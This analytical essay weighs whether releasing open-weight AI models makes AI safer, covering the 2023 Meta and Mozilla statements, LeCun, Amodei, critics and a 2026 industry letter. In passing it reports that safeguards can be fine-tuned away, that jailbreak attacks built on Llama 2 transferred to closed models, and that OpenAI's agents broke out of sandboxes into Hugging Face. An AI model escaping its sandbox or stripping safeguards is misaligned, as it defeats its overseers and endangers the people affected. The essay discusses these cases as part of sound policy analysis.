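# The 2023 Meta and Mozilla statements on open AI, and whether openness makes AI safer

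## What the two statements say and who signed them

In 2023 two public statements defended releasing AI models for anyone to download. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published the first in July to accompany a language model called Llama 2. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the second at the end of October, in the week when governments met in Britain to discuss the dangers of AI. The people who signed the Meta statement made no claim about safety. The claim that openness makes AI safer appears in the Mozilla statement and in Meta's own writing about Llama 2.

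### Llama 2 and the meaning of "open"

A language model stores what it learns in training as weights, a very long list of numbers that is enough to run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through its service, so it can monitor how they use it and cut off access. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known closed model in 2023. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system, and the information needed to do so.

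The choice matters for safety because of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to build in safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and they add other safeguards to the service around the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model without that service and fine-tune it again. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and existing technology.

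Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on July 18, free for research and most commercial use, and offered the weights along with starting code. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a basic version and a chat version, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They also trained a 34-billion version, but held it back because they had not had time to "red team" it sufficiently, meaning to attack it on purpose to see what it could be made to do.

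Meta did not release the training data for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues report that they trained on 2 trillion word fragments from publicly available sources, used nothing from Meta's own products, and tried to remove sites full of personal information, but they do not list the sources. They describe fine-tuning at length so that others can reproduce it. An outsider could therefore run Llama 2, alter it and study its behaviour, but could not rebuild it from scratch. Few would have wanted to pay for that anyway, because the initial training took 3.3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips.

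Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Nobody may use the model or its output to improve a different large language model. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, weapons development, malware, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it. That person is then legally required to delete the model, but Meta cannot remotely disable a copy on someone else's computer.

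The threshold of 700 million monthly users seemed aimed at particular rivals. In *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough*, Robison (2023) noted that Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users that year and that analysts expected TikTok to have about 834 million. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system", though he thought it was far more open than other recent releases of comparable models.

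Meta called it open source anyway, and the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, objected. The definition is the usual test for software licences, and it forbids discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. The user threshold breaks the first of these rules and the acceptable use policy breaks the second. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Stephen O'Grady, an analyst of software licensing, made the same point in a comment that OpenUK reproduced: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." A year later, the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* extended the complaint to Llama 3.

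People who distrust Meta can sometimes use this objection, but it doesn't help those who think Meta released too much, because the Open Source Initiative wanted fewer restrictions. The Initiative argued that a licence should not rule out any field of use, since nobody can know what will turn out to be good or bad. It named the bans on uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances as possible losses to society. A ban on dangerous uses, which people worried about misuse would want to keep, is one of the things that disqualifies a licence as open source. Llama 2 had open weights, but its data and licence terms kept it from being open-source AI.

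### Three sentences from Meta's supporters

Meta published a three-sentence statement alongside the release. In the first sentence, the signers support "an open innovation approach to AI". In the second, they write that responsible and open innovation gives everyone a stake in how AI develops, "bringing visibility, scrutiny and trust to these technologies". The third reads, "Opening today's Llama models will let everyone benefit from this technology."

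The statement mentions neither safety nor competition. The word "scrutiny" comes closest to a safety argument, since a reader can infer that if more people examine the model, they will find more of its flaws and somebody will fix them. But the signers did not write that, and a person can believe that outsiders should be able to inspect a technology without believing that the benefits of inspection outweigh the harms of misuse. "Everyone" is also slightly overstated, given the 700 million clause.

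The word "today's", which is also in the title ("Today's AI"), means that the signers made no commitment about later, stronger models. Endorsing the release of Llama 2 was fairly modest, because it was behind the best models of July 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, Touvron and colleagues give the largest Llama 2 a score of 68.9%, against 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The gap with GPT-4 was wider on a test of writing code, where Llama 2 scored 29.9% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

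Meta itself went further in its July 18 announcement, writing of its open approach, "And we believe it's safer," because a generation of developers and researchers could stress-test the models and fix problems quickly. Touvron and colleagues added the economic argument that open release decentralises expertise and gives small organisations "a more level playing field". The listed supporters did not sign either claim, so the list doesn't show that they agreed with them.

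### The Mozilla statement and its occasion

By October the debate was more about what governments would do than about one model. President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on October 30, according to the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. On November 1 the British government opened a two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Campaigners had already protested outside Meta's San Francisco office in September against the release of model weights. Some investors and founders feared rules that only the largest companies could afford to meet. Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, who had signed the Meta statement, said that governments must not "preemptively anoint winners", the Press Herald reported.

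Mozilla released its statement around the time of the executive order and the summit. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which Mozilla posted the following week, Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author were fairly positive about the executive order. The order told the Commerce Department to collect views on both the risks and the benefits of models with widely available weights, which left the matter open. They were less positive about the summit, where they saw too much self-regulation by companies and hints of a licensing system for large language models. They worried most that some people were using the fear of human extinction to argue for rules that would shut down open-source AI.

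Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* opens with a call for "openness, transparency, and broad access". The signers grant that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They reply that the same holds for proprietary technology, which is true but a weak defense, since it leaves open which kind people abuse more, or to worse effect. They also make a more substantive claim, that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They support it by saying "we have seen time and time again" that this is so, but they don't name a case.

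A warning about power follows. Governments that rush into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition and innovation. The signers do not oppose regulation as such, and one of their own aims involves regulators directly. They ask for investment in "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, to serve three purposes:

1. Independent research and shared knowledge, so that people understand the capabilities, risks and harms of AI sooner.
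2. Public scrutiny and accountability, with help for regulators to adopt tools that monitor large AI systems.
3. Lower barriers to entry for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

The second of these does not require anyone to release weights, since a developer could give inspectors access to a closed model. The first might not either, depending on how much access outside researchers get. The third depends most heavily on models that people can download and build on. "Openness" in the Mozilla statement is thus much broader than what Meta did with Llama 2, and the signers acknowledge this, describing themselves as holding "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". We can't tell from a signature whether that person would publish the weights of any particular model.

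The statement also makes two claims of very different strength. The weaker is that it is "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think tight proprietary control is the only path to safety. Anyone who thinks some other arrangement might work, or that closed control is not enough by itself, can accept this and still want the most dangerous models kept closed. The stronger claim is the closing line, "openness is an antidote, not a poison", which means that openness removes more danger than it adds. It makes no exception for very capable models. The weaker claim gives no reason to accept the stronger one, which would require evidence that scrutiny of open models prevents more harm than their misuse causes.

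Surman and his co-author seem to have had the weaker one in mind. Their explanation of the letter a week later was more cautious than the slogan and easier to defend. They wrote that open source and open science are "neither a silver bullet nor a danger", and called them tools for understanding risks, strengthening accountability and increasing competition. They also acknowledged that companies can misuse open source to consolidate their power.

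### The signers

Meta's list has about a hundred names, nearly all of them executives, investors and academics from outside the company. They include Drew Houston of Dropbox, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman of Greylock, seven people from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and professors from Berkeley, Harvard and several African, Indian and Latin American universities. Exceptions include Teki Akuetteh of the Africa Digital Rights Hub and, on the current list, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Al Olama. The minister must have joined later, because Viewpoint Tech News' *Statement of Support for Meta’s Open Approach to Today’s AI*, a copy from July 2023, does not include his name. A fair number of the signers stood to gain from the release, including executives of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell the chips on which people run such models.

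The Mozilla statement had many more signers, and they were a more mixed group. Over 1,500 people signed within about a week, and 1,821 signed in all. They include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Several were known as critics of large technology companies, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Stefano Maffulli signed as head of the Open Source Initiative, which had rebuked Meta over the Llama 2 licence three months before. Some signers had a commercial interest here too, as three came from Mistral, a French start-up that releases open-weight models.

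The two lists do overlap. Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, and John Borthwick, who runs the investment firm Betaworks, are on both. (The two publishers later found common cause too, when Meta and Mozilla joined other organisations behind the 2026 industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".)

Mozilla's signatories include Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Joelle Pineau, a research leader at Meta. LeCun is on neither the July 2023 copy of Meta's list nor the current one. His absence doesn't suggest that he disagreed, because Meta was gathering endorsements from outsiders.

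LeCun supported the release of Llama 2. In an interview about the model, Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*, his argument is mostly about power. If people come to do everything online through an AI assistant, he said, "You want that AI system to be open source and to be transparent", because so much will depend on it, and only wide access can keep a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling it. He accepted that some users would abuse the model. On safety, he compared current models to a car that does three miles an hour and crashes often, and said a faster car with brakes, seatbelts and airbags is in many ways safer. This is an argument for better models, and openness matters to it only as the quickest way to get them. He also dismissed the risk that AI would destroy humanity as "preposterous" because the language models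 of the time could not plan or understand the world, but that reason does not apply to much stronger systems.

LeCun made the fullest public version of his case between the two statements, at a Senate hearing on September 19. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) does not mention Llama 2 by name, but presents the open sharing of current technology as one way to start addressing both safety and access. According to the hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, argued that social media companies had also promised to democratise access and had never put the guardrails in place. LeCun replied that the AI systems released so far were "basic infrastructure", and that open platforms had won on the internet because they were more secure, easier to customise and safer.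 He named no particular guardrail. But his written testimony contains a qualification missing from the statement he signed six weeks later: "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced."

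## The case that openness makes AI safer

LeCun and the signers of the two statements draw on a common argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders can inspect and test an open model without its developer's permission.
2. When more people test a model, they find more of its faults.
3. Once people know about a fault, developers can fix it and regulators can respond to it.
4. Since anyone can run and alter the model, no single company decides what is safe.

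Neither statement makes this whole argument. Meta's supporters went no further than scrutiny. Mozilla's signers claimed that scrutiny leads to safety without explaining how anyone would repair a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Their warning about concentrated power comes closest to the fourth step, but it was mainly about competition, not who decides what is safe.

In his Senate testimony, LeCun argued that open release lets more people look for vulnerabilities, which can then be "mitigated in a transparent way by an open community". He also expected an open model to become an industry standard, "much like the model of the Internet in 1992", so that everyone would build on the same base and improve it together. But everyone who built on that model would also share its faults.

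Access to the weights helps with testing. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that some standard measures used in safety testing need the probabilities behind a model's answers, which closed services such as GPT-4 did not provide. Researchers who have the weights can also study what happens inside the model. A company that runs its own copy also knows that the model won't change without warning, as a closed model can when its developer updates it.

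### The comparison with software

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with open-source software. LeCun reminded the senators that programs such as Linux run the infrastructure of the internet. When somebody finds a flaw in Linux, a programmer can trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them and publish a patch. In *A Third Way on AI*, Mozilla gave an example from AI development, where open source had already helped people catch critical bugs in developers' tools. But those bugs, known as ShellTorch, were in ordinary software around the models, where one would expect the comparison to hold, so they are not evidence of whether people can find and repair faults in the weights.

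*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) notes that nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, so a tester who gets dangerous advice out of it has found a symptom, and there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can fine-tune the model until the advice stops, but has no simple way to check that the cause is gone. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-authored, acknowledges that there seems to be no trivial way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining the whole system. It mentions efforts to let volunteers submit patches to a model's weights, as they do with software, but only as research still under way.

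Even if the developer produces a better version, people can keep using the old copies. The same is true of software, and many companies run programs that are years out of date. But a company with an unpatched server is the likely victim of the flaw, so it has a reason to install the patch. Someone who wants a model's help with fraud has a reason to keep the old version, because the fault makes it useful. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for accidents, where the person running the model wants it to work properly, but badly for deliberate misuse.

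François and colleagues concentrated on unintentional harm and misuse by people with little skill, and largely set aside attacks by skilled adversaries. This choice is defensible, since they think casual abuse, premature deployment and well-intentioned developers account for many of today's most pressing risks. But it makes their finding that openness "can enhance safety" much narrower than the slogan that openness is an antidote.

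For misuse, a better comparison is with security tools that both attackers and defenders can use. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, on the consensus among security experts that publishing such tools does more good than harm, because defenders benefit and attackers will often get hold of them anyway. This argument could hold even if nobody can patch a released model. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, concedes that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw, but predicts that others will help limit the harm, with banks blocking transactions, security companies fixing vulnerabilities, and suppliers controlling the ingredients of dangerous weapons. All of this depends on attackers gaining little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and on defenders being able to act in time.

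### LeCun on who controls AI

LeCun worries less about faults in any one model than about who controls the technology. As Futurism reported, he thought powerful companies seizing control of AI was a far bigger threat than a hypothetical doomsday. In a thread on X while he was still at Meta, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and that he and another executive argued vehemently for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed.

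In June 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun extended his 2023 argument about AI assistants in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that every assistant is biased, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all of them, those companies will shape what everybody reads. He considers this very dangerous for culture, democracy and human rights. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, but they could adapt an open one. LeCun wants many different assistants for the same reason that people want a diverse press. He is therefore promoting Project Tapestry, whose partners would train a shared model together while keeping their data to themselves. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica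 agreed with him.

This argument doesn't depend on outside testers finding faults. But it is about safety only in a broad sense, and it doesn't show that misuse is a small problem. LeCun's case for openness holds only if misuse is a fairly small problem, since a wide choice of assistants would not make up for a serious biological attack. He told the UN audience that such dangers are "very widely overstated". He said that limiting access to AI for security reasons is like limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and "akin to medieval obscurantism".

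He had made the same charge days earlier at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, where French Tech Journal also quotes him on the "arrogance and superiority complex" of thinking that only a few people can control AI. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reported that LeCun was attacking a US decision to block foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's closed models, as well as rules on open models. The decision is a good example of what he fears, because a government can cut people off from a closed service much more easily than from a model already on their own computers.

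The printing press is a weaker example. It fits if language models mostly spread existing knowledge, which is how LeCun sees them. But in the UN speech he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said these systems can invent new things because a computer can check the results. That exception applies to cyberattacks, one of the dangers he calls overstated, because coding is a central skill in them.

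In November 2026 LeCun made the charge against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. That fear now looks exaggerated. A Chinese report on the feud, 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), cites a test by Cornell researchers in which the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, while a version half the size, which OpenAI had released earlier, scored 6.72.

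Still, a false alarm about GPT-2 is weak evidence about far more capable models. Amodei says he has "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Even if LeCun is right about Amodei's motives, the dangers might be real.

LeCun is just as relaxed about AI agents that break out of their test environments. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run agents. He may well be right, but that is an awkward argument for someone who wants everybody to have the weights. OpenAI has more money and expertise than nearly anyone who downloads a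 model, so if it can't build a decent sandbox, many others will build worse ones.

### Mozilla's later work

Mozilla and its allies made a more cautious version of the claim. In *A Third Way on AI*, Mozilla treated open source as one of three ways to govern AI, alongside regulation that holds companies accountable and competition law that stops large firms from buying up or shutting out smaller ones.

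In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter to the US Commerce Department, which was collecting views on open-weight models. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), had nearly 50 signers. According to Mozilla (2024), the signers asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk and cited research from Stanford and Princeton that had found limited evidence of new risks. Where openness does make a risk worse, they preferred rules on how people deploy AI over limits on sharing models.

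This position is more careful than the 2023 slogan because it allows that openness can sometimes make things worse. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That seems reasonable for the models of early 2024, but a lack of evidence about those models is little guide to later ones. Rules on deployment can work for a bank or a hospital, which regulators know how to find, but they work much less well for an anonymous criminal with a copy of the weights.

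Meanwhile Mozilla and Columbia University had started a series of workshops, the Columbia Convening, to work out what "open" should mean. After the first, in February 2024, Basdevant and colleagues proposed treating openness as a matter of degree. They divide a model into its data, code and weights, and ask how openly the developer releases each part, and with what documentation, safeguards and licence. Each part allows a different kind of scrutiny:

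- With the training data, researchers can look for bias and hate speech at the source.
- With copies of the model saved partway through training, they can study how it learns.
- With the finished weights, they can test the result and examine its insides.

By this standard, Llama 2 allowed less scrutiny than the word "open" suggests. Basdevant and colleagues also list fifteen possible benefits of openness, only one of which is finding bugs and security flaws. They note that openness might be debatable on security grounds and still help competition. Separating the benefits this way is sensible, but it means that the other fourteen cannot settle the safety question.

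The second workshop, in November 2024, focused on safety. Basdevant and colleagues had already argued that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including input and output filters. François and colleagues found that the tools for building such systems often duplicated one another or didn't work together. This particularly affects developers who use open models, because most closed services come with some filters built in. There were also few defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In 2023 the signers had described openness itself as the antidote, but a year later many of them were listing safety tools that open models still needed.

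### The 2026 letter

The fullest restatement of the case was an industry letter. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and Axios reported that the shock prompted American companies to defend open weights in Washington. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the resulting letter, which had 235 corporate signers by early August.

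Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes more than Mozilla's statement, whose signers treated the risks as common to open and closed models. The 2026 signers acknowledge a difference: after an open model is released, its developer no longer controls the weights, and it is hard to track altered copies or undo the changes. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to keep up.

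They then argue that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The point about undetected failure is the strongest. If only the developer can look inside a model, the public depends on that developer to notice a fault and admit to it. The point about breaches is weaker, because keeping a model's weights closed reduces the risk that thieves will get them, whereas releasing the weights gives everyone the access a thief would gain.

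The signers also warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure." But a popular open model can be one too. AI Frontiers counted over 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a fault in an original model could carry over into many of its derivatives. Having several models that different teams built independently protects against a common failure. Openness adds to that variety if it brings in more developers, but reduces it if everyone settles on the single standard that LeCun described to the Senate.

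Most of the signers have a commercial interest in the outcome. The chipmakers whose executives backed Meta in 2023 are also on this list. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral have built much of their AI business on open weights. Many of the smaller companies would have to pay for closed models if open ones weren't available. The safety argument comes after three paragraphs on wider access, stronger competition and customers' control over their own technology. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond the list of signers.

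Google and OpenAI signed too, although they sell closed models and LeCun had accused their leaders of lobbying. Anthropic did not sign, and disputed parts of the case. Signing did not commit anyone to releasing anything, which may explain why Meta could sign a year after suggesting it might keep its most capable future models closed.

Mozilla was among the first 25 signers, according to National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*. It also has a stake in open AI through its own venture, Mozilla.ai. In 2023, Mozilla wanted both open source and regulation, with ways to hold companies accountable for harm. The 2026 signers call for public investment, protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and no "premature restrictions on open models".

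## The critics' case: misuse, irreversible release and the limits of the claim

The main critics of open release were not responding to either 2023 statement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his case to the US Senate a week after Llama 2 came out, when a senator asked about Meta's models. Protesters at Meta's San Francisco office that September objected to its policy of releasing weights, a month before Mozilla published its statement. The fullest academic version of the case, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It discusses Llama 2 but mentions neither statement.

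The critics' arguments still apply to Mozilla's claim that openness makes technology safer. They hardly apply to the Meta statement, which endorsed opening only "today's" models, because several of the critics also thought those models were fairly harmless.

### Misuse and Amodei's testimony

At the hearing on July 25, 2023, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, gave the example of people turning Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, into a tool specifically for producing nonconsensual sexual material. He then asked about Llama. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Amodei replied that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, change what it is willing to do and revoke a user's access, but that after an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands."

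People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to stop that. A licence like Llama 2's adds little protection, because breaches are hard to trace and somebody planning serious harm won't worry about breaking a contract.

Anyone who downloads a released model also avoids the expense of training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Flooding the internet with propaganda would still take a lot of computing, but an attacker looking for one serious flaw in a power grid's software might need only a few good answers.

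Seger and colleagues accept that people also misuse closed models, but they count it as a danger of openness that one company's release can expose another company's model. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to develop attacks that then succeeded against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. This research also illustrates what Mozilla's signers had in mind, because outsiders found a weakness that several closed models shared.

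Amodei's testimony was milder than his most quoted phrase, "a very dangerous path". He told the senators that open source is good for most sciences, that small and medium models aren't seriously dangerous, and that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He wasn't sure that he objected to any of them. He worried about where the trend would lead, and expected the strongest models to bring serious biological risks within two to three years. In July 2026, he still described this danger as something that sufficiently capable models might bring, and did not name a released model that had reached that point.

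Two other witnesses used nuclear comparisons. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, repeated a question from the third winner, Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether you would allow nuclear bombs to be open source if they were software. The comparison assumes that the models are extremely dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. He said the label would not free the company from liability. Russell's comparison is more useful because it fits what Meta did, which was to release a model with a policy telling people not to misuse it.

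### The protest at Meta's office

Protesters gathered outside Meta's building on September 29, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. The organiser, Holly Elmore, wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines and aircraft, so that companies would have to make it safe before releasing it. The protest announcement, published in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), also pointed out that Meta had released the basic version of Llama 2 without any safety fine-tuning. People could therefore misuse that version without first having to remove safeguards.

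In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people worried about AI risk, Elmore (2023) called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". The best objection came from someone on the protesters' own side, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He replied that current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones most people in the field feared, and that he expected the Llama releases so far to do considerably more good than harm. He advised the protesters to base their objection to Meta's policy on what future models might be able to do. His comment got 125 votes, and the post got 114.

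Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later releases would be worse. Ngo worried that the word "unsafe" covered two very different claims. If the claim about current models turned out to be false, he wrote, people proposing policies in five or ten years would have to answer for it. Another commenter, Tyler Johnston, thought the public would barely notice the difference between the two claims, and that it mattered more in drafting laws.

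Ngo had the stronger argument. LeCun was still using OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 against Amodei seven years later. A warning about models that can already write convincing scam emails is easy to defend, but it isn't why most of these critics wanted to stop Meta, and opponents can reply that scammers did well without such models.

Elmore did drop one complaint, that Meta was exploiting the open-source community's goodwill because its licence wasn't truly open source. Ngo had called the complaint the exact opposite of the other objections.

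### A danger discovered after release

If the case rests on future models, it matters more that nobody can take back a release. Amodei told the senators that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, companies would test a model before release and wrongly conclude that it was safe. Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes draw new abilities out of a model many months after its release.

Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A month later a researcher discovers that the model can break into a type of software that many hospitals use, with very little help from the person running it. If the model is closed, its developer can:

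- search its records for customers who have already used this ability;
- suspend their accounts;
- block similar requests from everyone while it works on a better fix;
- withdraw the model entirely if the fix fails.

If the developer has released the weights, it can:

- take down its own download page, which leaves every existing copy working;
- publish a safer version and ask people to switch to it;
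- end the licence of anyone it catches misusing the model, if the licence allows that;
- warn the hospitals and the company that makes their software.

The warning may be worth more than everything else on the second list, and the developer of the closed model can give it too. But that developer can block the ability before warning people. With open weights, a public warning also tells attackers what their copies can do, so the hospitals have to repair their systems before the attackers can act.

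Attackers would keep the older version, and Seger and colleagues point out that honest users may too, because safety updates often remove abilities. An artist who uses an image generator for nudes has no reason to install a version that won't generate them.

The closed developer is in a better position, but it can't take back help the model has already given, and its new block may not work. It can also lose control of the weights. Meta meant to give the first version of Llama only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked online within about a week. The researcher in the example might also have needed the weights to find the problem at all, in which case a closed model could have had the same ability for a year without anyone noticing.

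The example shows that a company can't take back a model's weights once it has released them, whereas if it waits, it can still release them next year. It doesn't show that releasing weights is always a mistake. But it is a good reason to test more carefully before an open release than before a closed one. Seger and colleagues ask for this, and want the tests to cover what the model could do after people modify it as well as what it does on release. They don't want models that are too dangerous to release now to stay closed forever, because those models might become safe to release once society has better defences.

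### Krikorian's reply

Three years after the hearing, Mozilla's chief technology officer answered Amodei in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian argues that the power to revoke access is a term in a company's contract rather than a feature of the model, so it binds only that company's customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Several of the companies that release the strongest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France, are mostly beyond the US government's reach. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

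Krikorian is right about the contract, since Anthropic can't cut off someone who is using a model from Moonshot. But it is too strong to say that dangerous people were never customers. Seger and colleagues cite evidence from online forums that criminals share ways of getting around models' safeguards, which they would hardly need if they all had models without safeguards. Some of them presumably use closed services, and they have more reason to when the closed models are much better.

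If the best open-weight model is a year behind the best closed ones, a criminal who wants the best help has to open an account with a company, which can close it. If a developer then releases the weights of a model as good as the closed ones, the criminal no longer needs an account, and revoking access becomes less effective for every company. Revocation fails here because of the release, so its failure can hardly show that the release did no harm.

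The argument is stronger when an equally capable open model is already available, because one more release then adds little and one company's restraint achieves little. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a few responsible American companies can contain the danger, and rules in one country may not be enough either. But release may still add risk, and if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a more dangerous model than the last on the grounds that the others were about to do the same.

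Krikorian also argues that the software around the model matters most. With the same open model, one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice hotline. That is true, and it's a fair reason to want open tools for building such software. But on misuse it supports the critics, because a scammer who has the weights can also write the software around them.

### How much openness requires the weights

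Seger and colleagues accept that openness has real benefits, but argue that developers can provide many of them without releasing the weights of their most dangerous models. Although they were not writing about Mozilla's three aims, their proposals match them fairly well.

| Mozilla's aim | Alternative to releasing the weights | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | A research service that gives approved outsiders deeper access than customers get | The developer decides who gets in and what they can study |
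| Independent research | Downloads for research groups that the developer has checked | Fewer people examine the model, and a copy may leak |
| Public scrutiny and accountability | Outside audits and red-teaming before release | A developer can pick a friendly auditor |
| Public scrutiny and accountability | Staged release, with weaker versions going out first through a service | The benefits come later, and competitors may take the market |
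| Public scrutiny and accountability | Rewards for members of the public who report safety failures | Testers see the model's answers but not its insides |
| Lower barriers to entry | Plug-ins that connect other companies' products to the model | Newcomers depend on the developer's service and on approval of their products |
| Lower barriers to entry | Downloads for businesses after checks on who they are and what they plan | An established company decides who can compete |

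For research, the alternatives to open release are decent but incomplete, since studying a model's insides takes nearly full access. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that this mattered less than it seemed, because the methods for doing so didn't yet work on the largest models and many academics lacked the computers to run them. Both limits could disappear. Seger and colleagues also worry about "independence by permission", in which researchers are free to publish but the company has already limited what they can investigate, and they suggest that an outside body should decide who gets access.

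There was little evidence that public scrutiny finds safety problems that developers miss. When OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. Audits look more promising, provided that companies can't choose the auditor or hide the results. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider making audits compulsory for the most dangerous models.

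The alternatives do worst at lowering barriers to entry. A start-up that needs a rival's approval for its product, and can lose access whenever the rival changes its terms, is in a much weaker position than one with its own copy of the weights. Seger and colleagues reply that open weights spread power less than people think. Training a leading model cost $10 million to $100 million even then, and a company like Meta can absorb the best work others build on its model and hire the people who built it. They would rather spread power through citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation. Those might give the public more say in what AI companies do, but they wouldn't help a small company in Nairobi build a product.

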